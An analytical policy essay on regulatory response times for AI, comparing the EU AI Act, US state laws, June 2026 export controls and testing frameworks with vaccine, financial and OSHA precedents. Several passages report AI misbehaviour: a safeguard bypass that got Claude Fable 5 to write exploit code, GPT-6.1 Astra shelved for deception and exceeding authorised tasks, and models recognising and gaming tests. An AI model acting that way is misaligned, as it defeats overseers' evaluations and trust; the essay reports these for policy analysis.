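Legislators added the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models last, but it took effect well before the high-risk duties. Its duties began to apply in August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office gained its full enforcement role in August 2026, a date that later amendments did not change, according to ComplexDiscovery.

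The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The official reason, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, is that the necessary standards and support measures should be in place first.

The Act's wording is general, so it relies on European technical standards to supply the detail. For example, it requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate and robust but doesn't specify how to measure this in software that ranks job applicants. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards weren't ready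 in time. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also lists guidelines and common specifications as missing. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* says companies had been concerned about the August 2026 date for the same reason.

Unfinished standards were only one motive for the amendments. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, describes the amendments as an attempt to reduce the regulatory burden as well as to fix implementation problems.

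About 80 months separate the Commission's proposal from December 2027. Negotiation makes up 32 of them, the final votes and publication 8, the original preparation period 24, and the postponement 16. Half of the wait therefore falls after the Act came into force, so faster lawmaking could have shortened only part of it.

The amendments moved fairly quickly by EU standards. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the Commission proposed them on 19 November 2025, and that negotiators reached a deal in May 2026 after failing in April. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline of 2 August. A company that had paid to meet that deadline learned only then that it needn't have hurried, while one that had counted on a delay saved money. Even a long public procedure can therefore leave companies unsure of their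 legal obligations until just before a deadline.

AI companies released several generations of frontier models in the meantime. When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, OpenAI's best-known model was GPT-3. OpenAI had released GPT-4 by the time the Act entered into force, and GPT-5 and GPT-6 by December 2026. Anthropic had no public model when the Act was proposed and has since released five numbered generations. If the length of tasks that AI agents can finish, as measured by METR, keeps doubling every 129 days, it will grow about 14-fold during the 16-month postponement alone.

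The Act is less outdated than a count of model generations suggests. Its high-risk duties attach to uses, so an employer's screening software will have to meet them whichever model it runs on. The delay still harms people who apply for jobs or loans, because they go without this protection for longer. The threshold of 10^25 calculations is more likely to become outdated, since it counts only the computing power used in training, and developers now also improve results by letting a model use more computing power while it answers. The Commission can adjust the threshold without a new statute.

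### California and New York

US states have passed far more AI laws than Congress has. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, nearly double the 2024 total, and almost 150 of them became law. Most concern particular uses, such as deepfakes. The two that matter most for frontier models come from California and New York.

California's first attempt, the 2024 bill SB 1047, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and made them liable if they didn't. The governor vetoed it. A narrower bill, SB 53, went from introduction to signature in about nine months in 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but requires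 incident reports within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California could move quickly the second time because it mostly made an existing practice compulsory and didn't have to wait for a standards body to develop one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that these frameworks already had much in common, including conditions for halting a model's deployment. The disadvantage is that each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

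Both laws apply to any new model that passes a computing threshold, so neither state has to write new rules for each generation of models. Incident reports should also shorten what Liu calls the observational lag, because officials will learn of failures within days. The laws' future is uncertain, however, because President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at curbing state AI laws. The order can't repeal them, but it directs the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

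### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments noticed autonomous weapons early. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, called for a moratorium on machines that choose and attack targets without human intervention. That year, members of a UN convention on inhumane weapons agreed to discuss these weapons.

Governments at the U.N. agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have yet to decide whether it will be binding. The agreement isn't a substantive response by Liu's definition because it changes nobody's obligations, so the delay is still growing.

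The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. But in 1995 the same convention banned laser weapons designed to blind people, less than two years after expert talks began. The major military powers were willing to give up those weapons. Autonomous weapons are much more valuable to them, which explains the 13 years better than the speed of the technology does.

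### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's security team told the White House. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts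 Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

The Commerce Department could act this quickly because export law exempts it from notice and comment and from most court review. It therefore skipped every step that makes an ordinary US rule take months or years. Export law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if that person is in California.

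It also skipped the steps that test evidence. The letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic examined the Amazon report and found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If this is right, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable was withdrawn.

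Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government may have known more than it told the company. The government's public explanation clarifies little. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

There is still a reasonable case for acting first. If the bypass had been serious, attackers could have used it while officials wrote a careful report. The order was also easy to reverse. White House adviser David Sacks said early on that the administration wanted the problem fixed and the model back on sale as soon as possible. The department approved Mythos for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

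But the order was much broader than the problem. It covered Mythos, although the reported bypass concerned Fable's safeguards. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries who were using the model.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that the department dropped its licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments, including giving officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The government got useful concessions, but it negotiated them privately, so other companies learned little about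 what would get their own models withdrawn.

In June, officials and companies had no agreed way to decide how bad a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. If officials had already had such a scale, they might have reached a better decision just as quickly.

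### The unpublished testing framework

Ten days before the export controls, President Trump signed an order on testing frontier models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers show the government their most capable models early. The National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

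The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". Officials could have longer before public release, for example up to 51 days if partners receive the model three weeks before the public does. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

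Officials finished the White House framework for testing AI models in early August, roughly on schedule and about four months after Mythos Preview was announced. Many federal rules take longer than that to go from draft to final version. But the White House chose not to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still withholding details.

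The little that is known about the framework came out through briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep control of the underlying files, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Leaving out open models is a large gap because no order can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

Semafor takes a milder view of the secrecy, saying that the government has no settled testing method to hide yet. If so, the case for secrecy is weaker, because outside experts could help improve methods that are still crude, and officials could publish the procedure while keeping the hacking tests classified.

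By its own terms, the order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security argues that a president couldn't have created such a system by decree anyway, because courts would quickly block it without a statute. Yet on 26 June, two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials cleared a broad launch around 8 July. OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default (RANE, 2026).

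The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank opposes the administration on most things, but its reasoning on this point is sound. A company that has just seen a rival lose its best product for 19 days will probably agree to a request from the same government. The think tank accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that without published rules or court review, officials could favour one company over another and nobody could tell. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), by the same author, adds that it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

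Saif Khan, who advised the previous administration on technology, blames the improvisation on a lack of preparation. In remarks quoted by PYMNTS, he said officials had dismissed the risks and so hadn't hired the experts they needed, which resulted in an "almost vibes-based system". If he is right, officials moved quickly in June partly because they hadn't prepared earlier.

### How long safety bodies get to test a model

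Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, and the United States announced a counterpart (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) the same month. Both governments acted within a year of ChatGPT's release, but neither body had the legal power to demand a model, so both depended on agreements with developers. The American body signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

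Few figures are available on how long testers get. When the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that some testers of o3 had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

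The table compares testing times with the gaps between releases of one company's top model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) dates the middle release, Fable 5.1, to 1 September.

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Testing of GPT-4 before release | 6 months |
| Testing of o3, for some testers | Under 7 days |
| METR's minimum for one evaluation | 7 to 14 days |
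| Government access in the May 2026 draft order | Up to 90 days |
| Government access in the signed order | Up to 30 days |
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 84 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 69 days |

A 30-day test fits comfortably between two of Anthropic's releases, but a 90-day test would have been longer than either gap. A body that tests every company's models needs more capacity. Suppose five developers each release a model every 75 days. A new model then arrives every 15 days on average, so if each test takes 30 days, the body needs enough staff for two tests at once to keep up. With staff for only one, it can test half of the models. More frequent releases therefore require more testers, but competitive pressure to launch, not the frequency itself, reduces the time for each test.

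Companies can also gain time by restricting a release at first, as Anthropic did. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company publicly launched a model of the same class less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were good enough.

More testing time doesn't solve every problem. Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts and nominees from over 30 countries, conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often recognise when they are being tested, and they exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass whether testing lasts 30 days or 90.

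Their report calls the wider mismatch an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that early rules can become entrenched as well as early technology. The Commerce Department's order is an example of acting early, though its quick reversal avoided entrenchment.

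The report is also subject to the delay it describes. Its first two full editions came out about a year apart, with shorter updates in between to compensate.

Extensive testing didn't prevent the June episode. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Nobody found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. The company had warned that people would probably find narrower bypasses, and the Amazon technique appears to have been one. A longer test might have found it sooner, but without an agreed threshold for action, officials would still have had to improvise a response.

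### A decision inside a company

OpenAI acted before its model reached the public, which in one respect made its decision the quickest. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

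A developer has large advantages over any government at this stage. It has the model months before anyone else, can run whatever tests it likes, and needs no legal authority to stop its own product. It can also act on concerns such as deception, which the June order's tests of hacking ability aren't designed to measure. The decision also had a real downside for OpenAI, which said in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

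The delay was short, however, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also wrote the standard that GPT-6.1 failed, ran the tests and judged the results, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was or whether the successor passed easily. And one shelved model is little evidence of how often companies hold back when they should, because a developer that found the same faults and launched anyway might not have announced them.

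## Which response times have a hard lower limit?

The US Commerce Department acted within three days of an AI model's release, while the EU's duties for high-risk AI will apply nearly eight years after the first policy paper. Whether the EU could have acted as quickly depends on what it was waiting for. Few delays have a hard lower limit, meaning one that no amount of money, staff, political will or computing can remove. A society could remove most other limits but chooses to keep them, sometimes for good reasons.

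| An institution waits for | Ways to shorten the wait | Hard floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Effects to appear | More users, better reporting, early warning signs | Yes, for proof of a delayed harm |
| People to read and deliberate | More readers, shorter documents, AI summaries | Yes, but usually hours or weeks, not years |
| Legally fixed periods to end | New legislation, emergency powers | No |
| Opposed parties to agree | Concessions, pressure, majority voting | No, but no upper limit either |
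| New staff, laboratories or equipment | Money, and starting before the need arises | Yes, for an institution that starts late |

A limit can bind one institution and not another. An agency can't waive a comment period that a statute requires, but the legislature can.

### Waiting for harm to appear

Suppose a regulator wants to show that a product harms fewer than 1 in 10,000 users a year. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n user-years is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the regulator needs about 30,000 user-years without a case.

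| Users | Time to gather 30,000 user-years |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 years |
| 30,000 | 1 year |
| 1 million | 11 days |
| 100 million | 2.6 hours |
| 1 billion | 16 minutes |

Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. That many users could supply the evidence in under 23 minutes. Rapid adoption leaves regulators less time to prepare but gives them data much sooner.

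The 16-minute figure holds only if people detect and report every case. If the regulator hears of only one case in a hundred, it needs 3 million user-years, which a billion users still supply in only 26 hours. But if nobody connects the harm with the product, the regulator will receive no reports however many users there are, and will wrongly conclude that the product is safe.

The rule also works only for harms that hardly ever occur without the product. Suppose a condition affects 1 in 100 people a year anyway, and the regulator wants to rule out an extra 1 in 10,000. It then needs roughly 5.4 million user-years of data, plus the same amount from similar people who don't use the product. A billion users generate 5.4 million user-years in two days. A comparison group is harder to find, because more than half of American adults already use generative AI, and those who don't may differ in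 age, work and health.

More users don't shorten the delay between exposure and harm. If a harm takes five years to appear, a regulator will wait at least five years to see it, even if a billion people use the product. A harm that requires a year of daily use also won't appear if those billion people each use the product for only 16 minutes.

The more people use a product, the more are harmed during this wait. If a product harmed 1 in 10,000 users a year and the first cases took five years to appear, it would by then have harmed 500 people if it had a million users, or 500,000 if it had a billion.

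Early warning signs can sometimes shorten the wait. For example, doctors treat high blood pressure without waiting for a stroke. But researchers had to follow patients for years to learn that blood pressure predicts strokes, so warning signs can't shorten the wait the first time a new kind of harm appears.

This lower limit applies to obtaining proof, but a government can act on a forecast instead. How much uncertainty it should accept is a political and legal choice.

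### How Covid-19 vaccines took eleven months

*A Review of the Progress and Challenges of Developing a Vaccine* reports that before 2020 a new vaccine typically took 10 to 15 years to develop, and that the fastest, for mumps, took about five. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took 340 days from design to authorisation in the United States. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* gives the dates for the first stage.

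| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Final design to first injection | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| First injection to start of the large trial | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Start of the large trial to first evidence of protection | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
| First evidence to emergency authorisation | 16 November to 18 December | 32 |

Covid-19 vaccines went through all the usual steps, but with much shorter waits between them. Companies normally finish one phase of trials and study the results before paying for the next. Moderna began phase 2 in late May while researchers were still following the phase 1 volunteers, and began phase 3 in July while phase 2 was still running. Factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* reports that the US government spent more than $18 billion on developing vaccines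 and buying doses in advance. This moved much of the financial risk from companies to taxpayers. The FDA also advised on trial design and reviewed results as they arrived.

Researchers still needed early safety and dosing results before they could give the vaccine to thousands of people. Participants received their second dose four weeks after the first, and the FDA wanted a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose. The gap between doses and the follow-up alone take about three months.

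The trial also had to wait for participants to catch Covid-19. Moderna's first analysis included 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. Cases accumulate faster in a larger trial or a worse epidemic, so the autumn surge in infections shortened the wait.

Society could have shortened this wait. In March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed replacing the phase 3 trial with one that deliberately infected volunteers. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* describes the promised saving as months of development time and thousands of lives. But scientists would first have had to prepare a suitable strain of the virus and win ethical approval. Britain's first study that deliberately infected people with the virus began in March 2021, after the first vaccines were in use.

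The fast trials were too small to rule out rare side effects. About 15,000 people received the vaccine in Moderna's phase 3 trial. If none of them had a given side effect, the rule of three would rule out only rates above 1 in 5,000. In spring 2021, European regulators linked AstraZeneca's vaccine to a clotting disorder that affected about 1 in 100,000 people. A trial would have to vaccinate 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Regulators therefore had to keep waiting for evidence on the rarest side effects after authorisation, while millions of people were receiving the vaccines.

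Scientists had also done much of the work before 2020. They had studied related coronaviruses and knew which protein to target, and Moderna had worked with US government scientists on the same kind of vaccine. For treatments, *Advancing development of medical countermeasures* finds that the most successful trials relied on the developers' existing staff and facilities. Regeneron began a phase 3 trial of its antibody drug in June 2020, had results by September and received emergency authorisation in November. The eleven months are therefore a poor guide to how quickly governments could respond to a threat nobody had studied.

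### Trading halts and bank rescues

In the share price crash of 6 May 2010, US officials had no time to decide anything. The quickest useful response came automatically from a futures exchange's system, which was programmed to pause trading if orders were about to push prices too far. At 2:45 p.m. it halted trading in a major stock index contract for five seconds, after which the contract's price began to recover.

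People had decided before the crash when trading should pause, so nobody had to decide during it. But the exchange could prepare only for the danger its engineers had described. Many individual share prices kept falling after the pause, and a few shares sold for a cent. The market-wide circuit breakers that stock exchanges had adopted after the 1987 crash didn't trigger, because the market as a whole never fell by the required 10%.

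After the crash, exchanges proposed on 18 May to pause trading in a major share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Regulators approved the pauses on 10 June, but the full official explanation of the crash came only on 30 September. Regulators could act before then because a short pause does limited damage even if they have misunderstood the cause.

The bank rescues of 2008 required a much larger decision. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, using an emergency power that dated from the 1930s. A wider rescue needed approval from Congress, which authorised $700 billion on 3 October, 18 days after the bankruptcy. Banks received the first money on 28 October.

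Congress gave up much of its usual scrutiny to act this fast, but its members still had to agree. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, and US share prices fell by about 7% that day. The House passed an amended version four days later. The fall in share prices and the added provisions changed votes, perhaps more than a longer debate would have.

Preparation helped here too, because Treasury officials had drafted an emergency plan for the banks in April 2008. They preferred to buy troubled mortgage assets and presented the bill to Congress on that basis, but by 14 October they had switched to buying shares in banks. The law's broad wording allowed the change, but it also meant that legislators had consented to a rather different rescue from the one they had debated.

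### OSHA's emergency standards and the courts

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, can skip notice and comment if workers face "grave danger" and an emergency standard is necessary to protect them. The standard takes effect on publication, but OSHA must replace it with a permanent one within six months. *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (Szymendera, 2022) lists all 11 emergency standards OSHA had issued by then.

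| What happened | Emergency standards |
|---|---|
| Nobody challenged it | Asbestos (1971), vinyl chloride (1974), the pesticide DBCP (1977) |
| It survived an attempt to suspend it | Acrylonitrile (1978) |
| A court struck down part of it | Fourteen carcinogens (1973) |
| A court suspended it or struck it down | Pesticides (1973), diving (1976), benzene (1977), asbestos (1983), Covid-19 vaccination or testing (2021) |
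| OSHA withdrew it after legal challenges | Covid-19 in health care (2021) |

Courts therefore blocked six of the 11 at least in part. For the 1983 asbestos standard, OSHA didn't have to wait for new deaths. It used studies that had followed earlier workers for decades to estimate that six months of tighter limits would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. But the court considered the estimate too uncertain to prove grave danger and, according to GAO, thought the analysis should face public scrutiny first.

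The court also noted that OSHA expected to issue a permanent standard within a year, but the standard arrived in June 1986, more than two years after the ruling. If OSHA's estimate was right, each six months of delay led to about 80 deaths. The delay came from the court's requirement of more certainty before the agency could act without public input, not from a natural limit, since the evidence already existed.

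The 2021 standard on vaccination or testing, which covered employers with at least 100 workers, lasted an even shorter time. OSHA issued it on 5 November, and a court suspended it the next day. Another court restored it in December, and the Supreme Court suspended it again on 13 January 2022, by six votes to three. OSHA had removed the delay before the rule took effect, but it still needed legal authority. The majority held that Congress had authorised OSHA to set workplace safety standards, not broad public health measures, according to ASSP's *OSHA Issues Emergency Temporary Standard on Vaccination and Testing* (2021).

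OSHA's Covid-19 standard for health care lasted longer, but the agency withdrew most of it after six months because it hadn't finished a permanent version. The agency estimates that a standard takes at least 26 months from published draft to final rule. But in the 1970s it replaced five emergency standards with permanent ones within a year, so the hard lower limit must be shorter than 26 months.

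Mine safety officials work for the same department and have had more success. They issued five emergency standards between 1987 and 2012, and nobody challenged any of them in court. Courts apply a less demanding test to mine safety rules, and regular inspections give officials much of the evidence before an emergency arises.

### Legal timetables and opposed interests

Legally fixed periods account for little of the total delay. The minimum comment period and the wait before a major rule takes effect add up to about three months, while OSHA estimates that it needs 52 to 138 months to produce a standard.

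Legislatures can also shorten their own procedures. The UK government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. The House of Commons completed all its stages in one day, although the bill was more than 300 pages long. Even elections can come quickly where the constitution permits. Britain's prime minister called an election on 22 May 2024, and people voted 43 days later. The US constitution doesn't allow an early presidential election, but Americans chose that restriction and could in theory remove it by amendment.

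Ratification is a case where the formal timetable may matter little. On 5 July 2022, NATO's members signed agreements to admit Finland and Sweden, which each member then had to ratify. Canada ratified them the same day, but Finland had to wait until April 2023 to join and Sweden until March 2024, mainly because Turkey and Hungary held out. Every member had the same agreements to ratify, so the difference in speed came from what their governments wanted.

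Disagreements have no fixed duration. The UN talks on autonomous weapons took 13 years to produce even an agreement to draft rules, while the US House reversed its vote on the bank rescue in four days. Majority voting can stop a holdout from blocking a decision, but countries often accept a treaty only because they can refuse to join or can block later decisions.

Some institutions consider delay worthwhile. In April 2026, one US department wrote procedural safeguards into its own regulations, arguing that the benefit of better rules would outweigh any delay, which it expected to be minimal (Federal Register, *Administrative rulemaking guidance and enforcement procedures*, 2026).

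Some evidence suggests that comment periods are useful. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) studied 42.3 million comments on US federal rules and found that about 30% of commenters bring specialised knowledge. Agencies directly adopted wording from 11% of the comments linked to provisions they changed, and from 26% of those linked to provisions they added. AI models made these classifications, and similar wording doesn't prove that a comment caused the change, since an agency may have had the same idea independently. But if even part of the effect is real, abolishing comment periods would save time at the expense of useful information.

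### Hiring and building

Money and staff can greatly shorten the work between the fixed periods. OSHA usually assigns about five people to a new standard. For its ergonomics rule, which covered injuries from repetitive or awkward work, it assigned nearly 50 full-time staff from its standards office, half its economists, and seven or eight lawyers. It finished the rule within a year of publishing the draft, a step that takes more than three years on average.

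But Congress annulled the rule soon afterwards. Extra staff had done nothing to persuade its opponents.

Deadlines also seem to speed up standard-setting. Congress or the courts set time limits for nine of the 58 OSHA standards that GAO examined, and those nine took 55 months on average. The other 49 averaged about 100 months, calculated from GAO's overall average. The comparison exaggerates the effect of deadlines, since at least three of the nine were also exempt from steps such as public comment.

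The time needed to train people and build facilities can still set a minimum response time for an institution that starts late. A government can hire a chemist with ten years' experience in a few weeks, but it can't train one that quickly. If every government wants the same kind of specialist at once, higher salaries mostly move existing specialists between employers. Countries can shorten their response to the next emergency by training people and equipping laboratories beforehand, but that means paying for capacity they may not use for years.

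### Drafting rules with AI

AI could shorten the delays that come from reading and writing, and some officials expect it to save a great deal of time. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel told colleagues, "We want good enough," and said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes to produce and should reach White House review within 30 days of the original idea.

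If OSHA could match the 30-day target and also collect and analyse comments in the legal minimum of 30 days, its timetable would change as follows, based on the agency's estimates.

| Stage | OSHA's estimate | Draft in 30 days | Comments in 30 days as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary work and drafting | 24–72 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Publishing the draft | 2–3 months | 2–3 months | 2–3 months |
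| Comments, hearings and analysis | 6–24 months | 6–24 months | 1 month |
| Writing the final rule, with White House review | 18–36 months | 18–36 months | 18–36 months |
| Publishing the final rule | 2–3 months | 2–3 months | 2–3 months |
| Total | 52–138 months | 29–67 months | 24–44 months |

The steps that don't get faster limit the total time saved, as in the bottleneck formula for AI research. AI could speed up the final rule too, but officials must decide at that stage which objections to accept.

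Even the 30-day draft is optimistic for an agency like OSHA, because much of the early work is gathering evidence. Its site visits usually need the employer's permission, and designing an industry survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year. A model can produce a fluent draft without this evidence, but the resulting rule is more likely to fail in court. At a demonstration for Transportation Department staff, Gemini produced a document that resembled a proposed rule but, according to one person present, appeared to lack the regulatory text. Newer models would presumably do better, but someone would still have to collect the evidence.

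Results have come more slowly than drafts. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, promised that AI would save 93% of the working hours involved in repealing rules and help eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The large number of proposals it predicted for autumn 2025 had not yet appeared when Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, discussed the plan. Even saving 93% of staff hours wouldn't cut the elapsed time by 93%, because much of that time is spent waiting.

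### Reading public comments with AI

Britain has better evidence on analyzing comments. A government tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240. Experts needed another 22 hours to check its work, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Horton (2025) reports in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days* that the results informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

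The experts spent 22 hours, or about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read everything. That may be reasonable if they checked a good sample. The team also reviewed stakeholders' responses by hand. But most of the public's responses probably went through a machine without anyone reading them.

The government says that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison overstates the tool's advantage, because software that copied one group would score 100% on the first measure. A standard accuracy score is fairer, and Consult still does slightly better on it, with 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, compared with 0.74 for the groups against each other.

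Results for local councils are more mixed. MHCLG, the UK housing ministry, reports in *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) that a tool called PlanAI cut one analysis from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. But removing personal details, formatting data and repeating the analysis took some councils two to three weeks. Since 18.5 hours is only about two and a half working days, a council using the tool for the first time on a small consultation might finish later than it would by hand.

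Reading comments also takes less calendar time than one might expect from their volume. If 50,000 responses average 100 words each, ten people reading at 240 words a minute could read them all in about a week, so careful human reading doesn't explain why a rule would take seven years. AI greatly reduces the work, which matters to an agency that can't spare ten people.

A summary also shapes what officials notice, which is a harder problem. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four AI models 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. All four identified whether a comment supported the rule with an average accuracy of 93% to 96%. But one model sorted the arguments into 137 themes on average and another into 237. Some of the difference comes from wording, since models may name the same theme differently. Even so, an agency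 that checked only whether the tool had separated supporters from opponents would learn little about how well it had represented their arguments.

An agency also can't skip the public and ask a model to predict the comments. When Spangher and colleagues asked models how proposed rules should change, only 18% to 30% of the AI feedback matched real comments. Most models' feedback was closer to the views of government and industry than to those of labour unions. The unmatched suggestions might still be good, but the low match means that simulated comments would leave out much of what people say, including their own experiences.

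### Running evaluations with AI

AI can also speed up the testing of other AI systems. The rule of three applies here too, with test runs in place of user-years. If a model completes 30,000 independent runs without a failure, its failure rate on that kind of task is probably below 1 in 10,000. If each run took ten minutes and 1,000 ran at once, the test would take five hours. A second model could grade the results.

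More computing power allows more test runs but doesn't make the test more realistic. A model that recognises tests could pass all 30,000 runs and still fail in use. Testers can double the number of runs to compensate for a grading model that misses half of all failures, but extra runs won't help if it misses every failure of a certain kind. Automated tests also can't show how five years of relying on an AI system affects its users.

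### Understanding and consent

People expect someone to understand a rule, answer for it and have the authority to impose it. If the public only needed the rule to be competent, AI might eventually remove most of the human time from rulemaking.

The minimum time needed to understand a rule is short. An official reading at 240 words a minute can finish a 100,000-word rule in about seven hours, and many officials can read it at the same time. Checking the rule takes longer. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that agencies should use AI only as fast as their staff can review its output. A lawyer can easily check an AI-generated claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but might have to repeat the whole analysis to check that it is consistent with every relevant decision.

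Ascher's principle makes staff numbers the limit again, and US agencies have been losing staff. The Transportation Department lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, in the year before its AI plan became public. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Agriculture Department IT official called human checking of AI work "untenable" for lack of resources. The official, who wasn't speaking about rulemaking, wanted tightly restricted AI agents to do the work and report back. The lack of resources is a budget decision, though, and hiring reviewers would reverse it.

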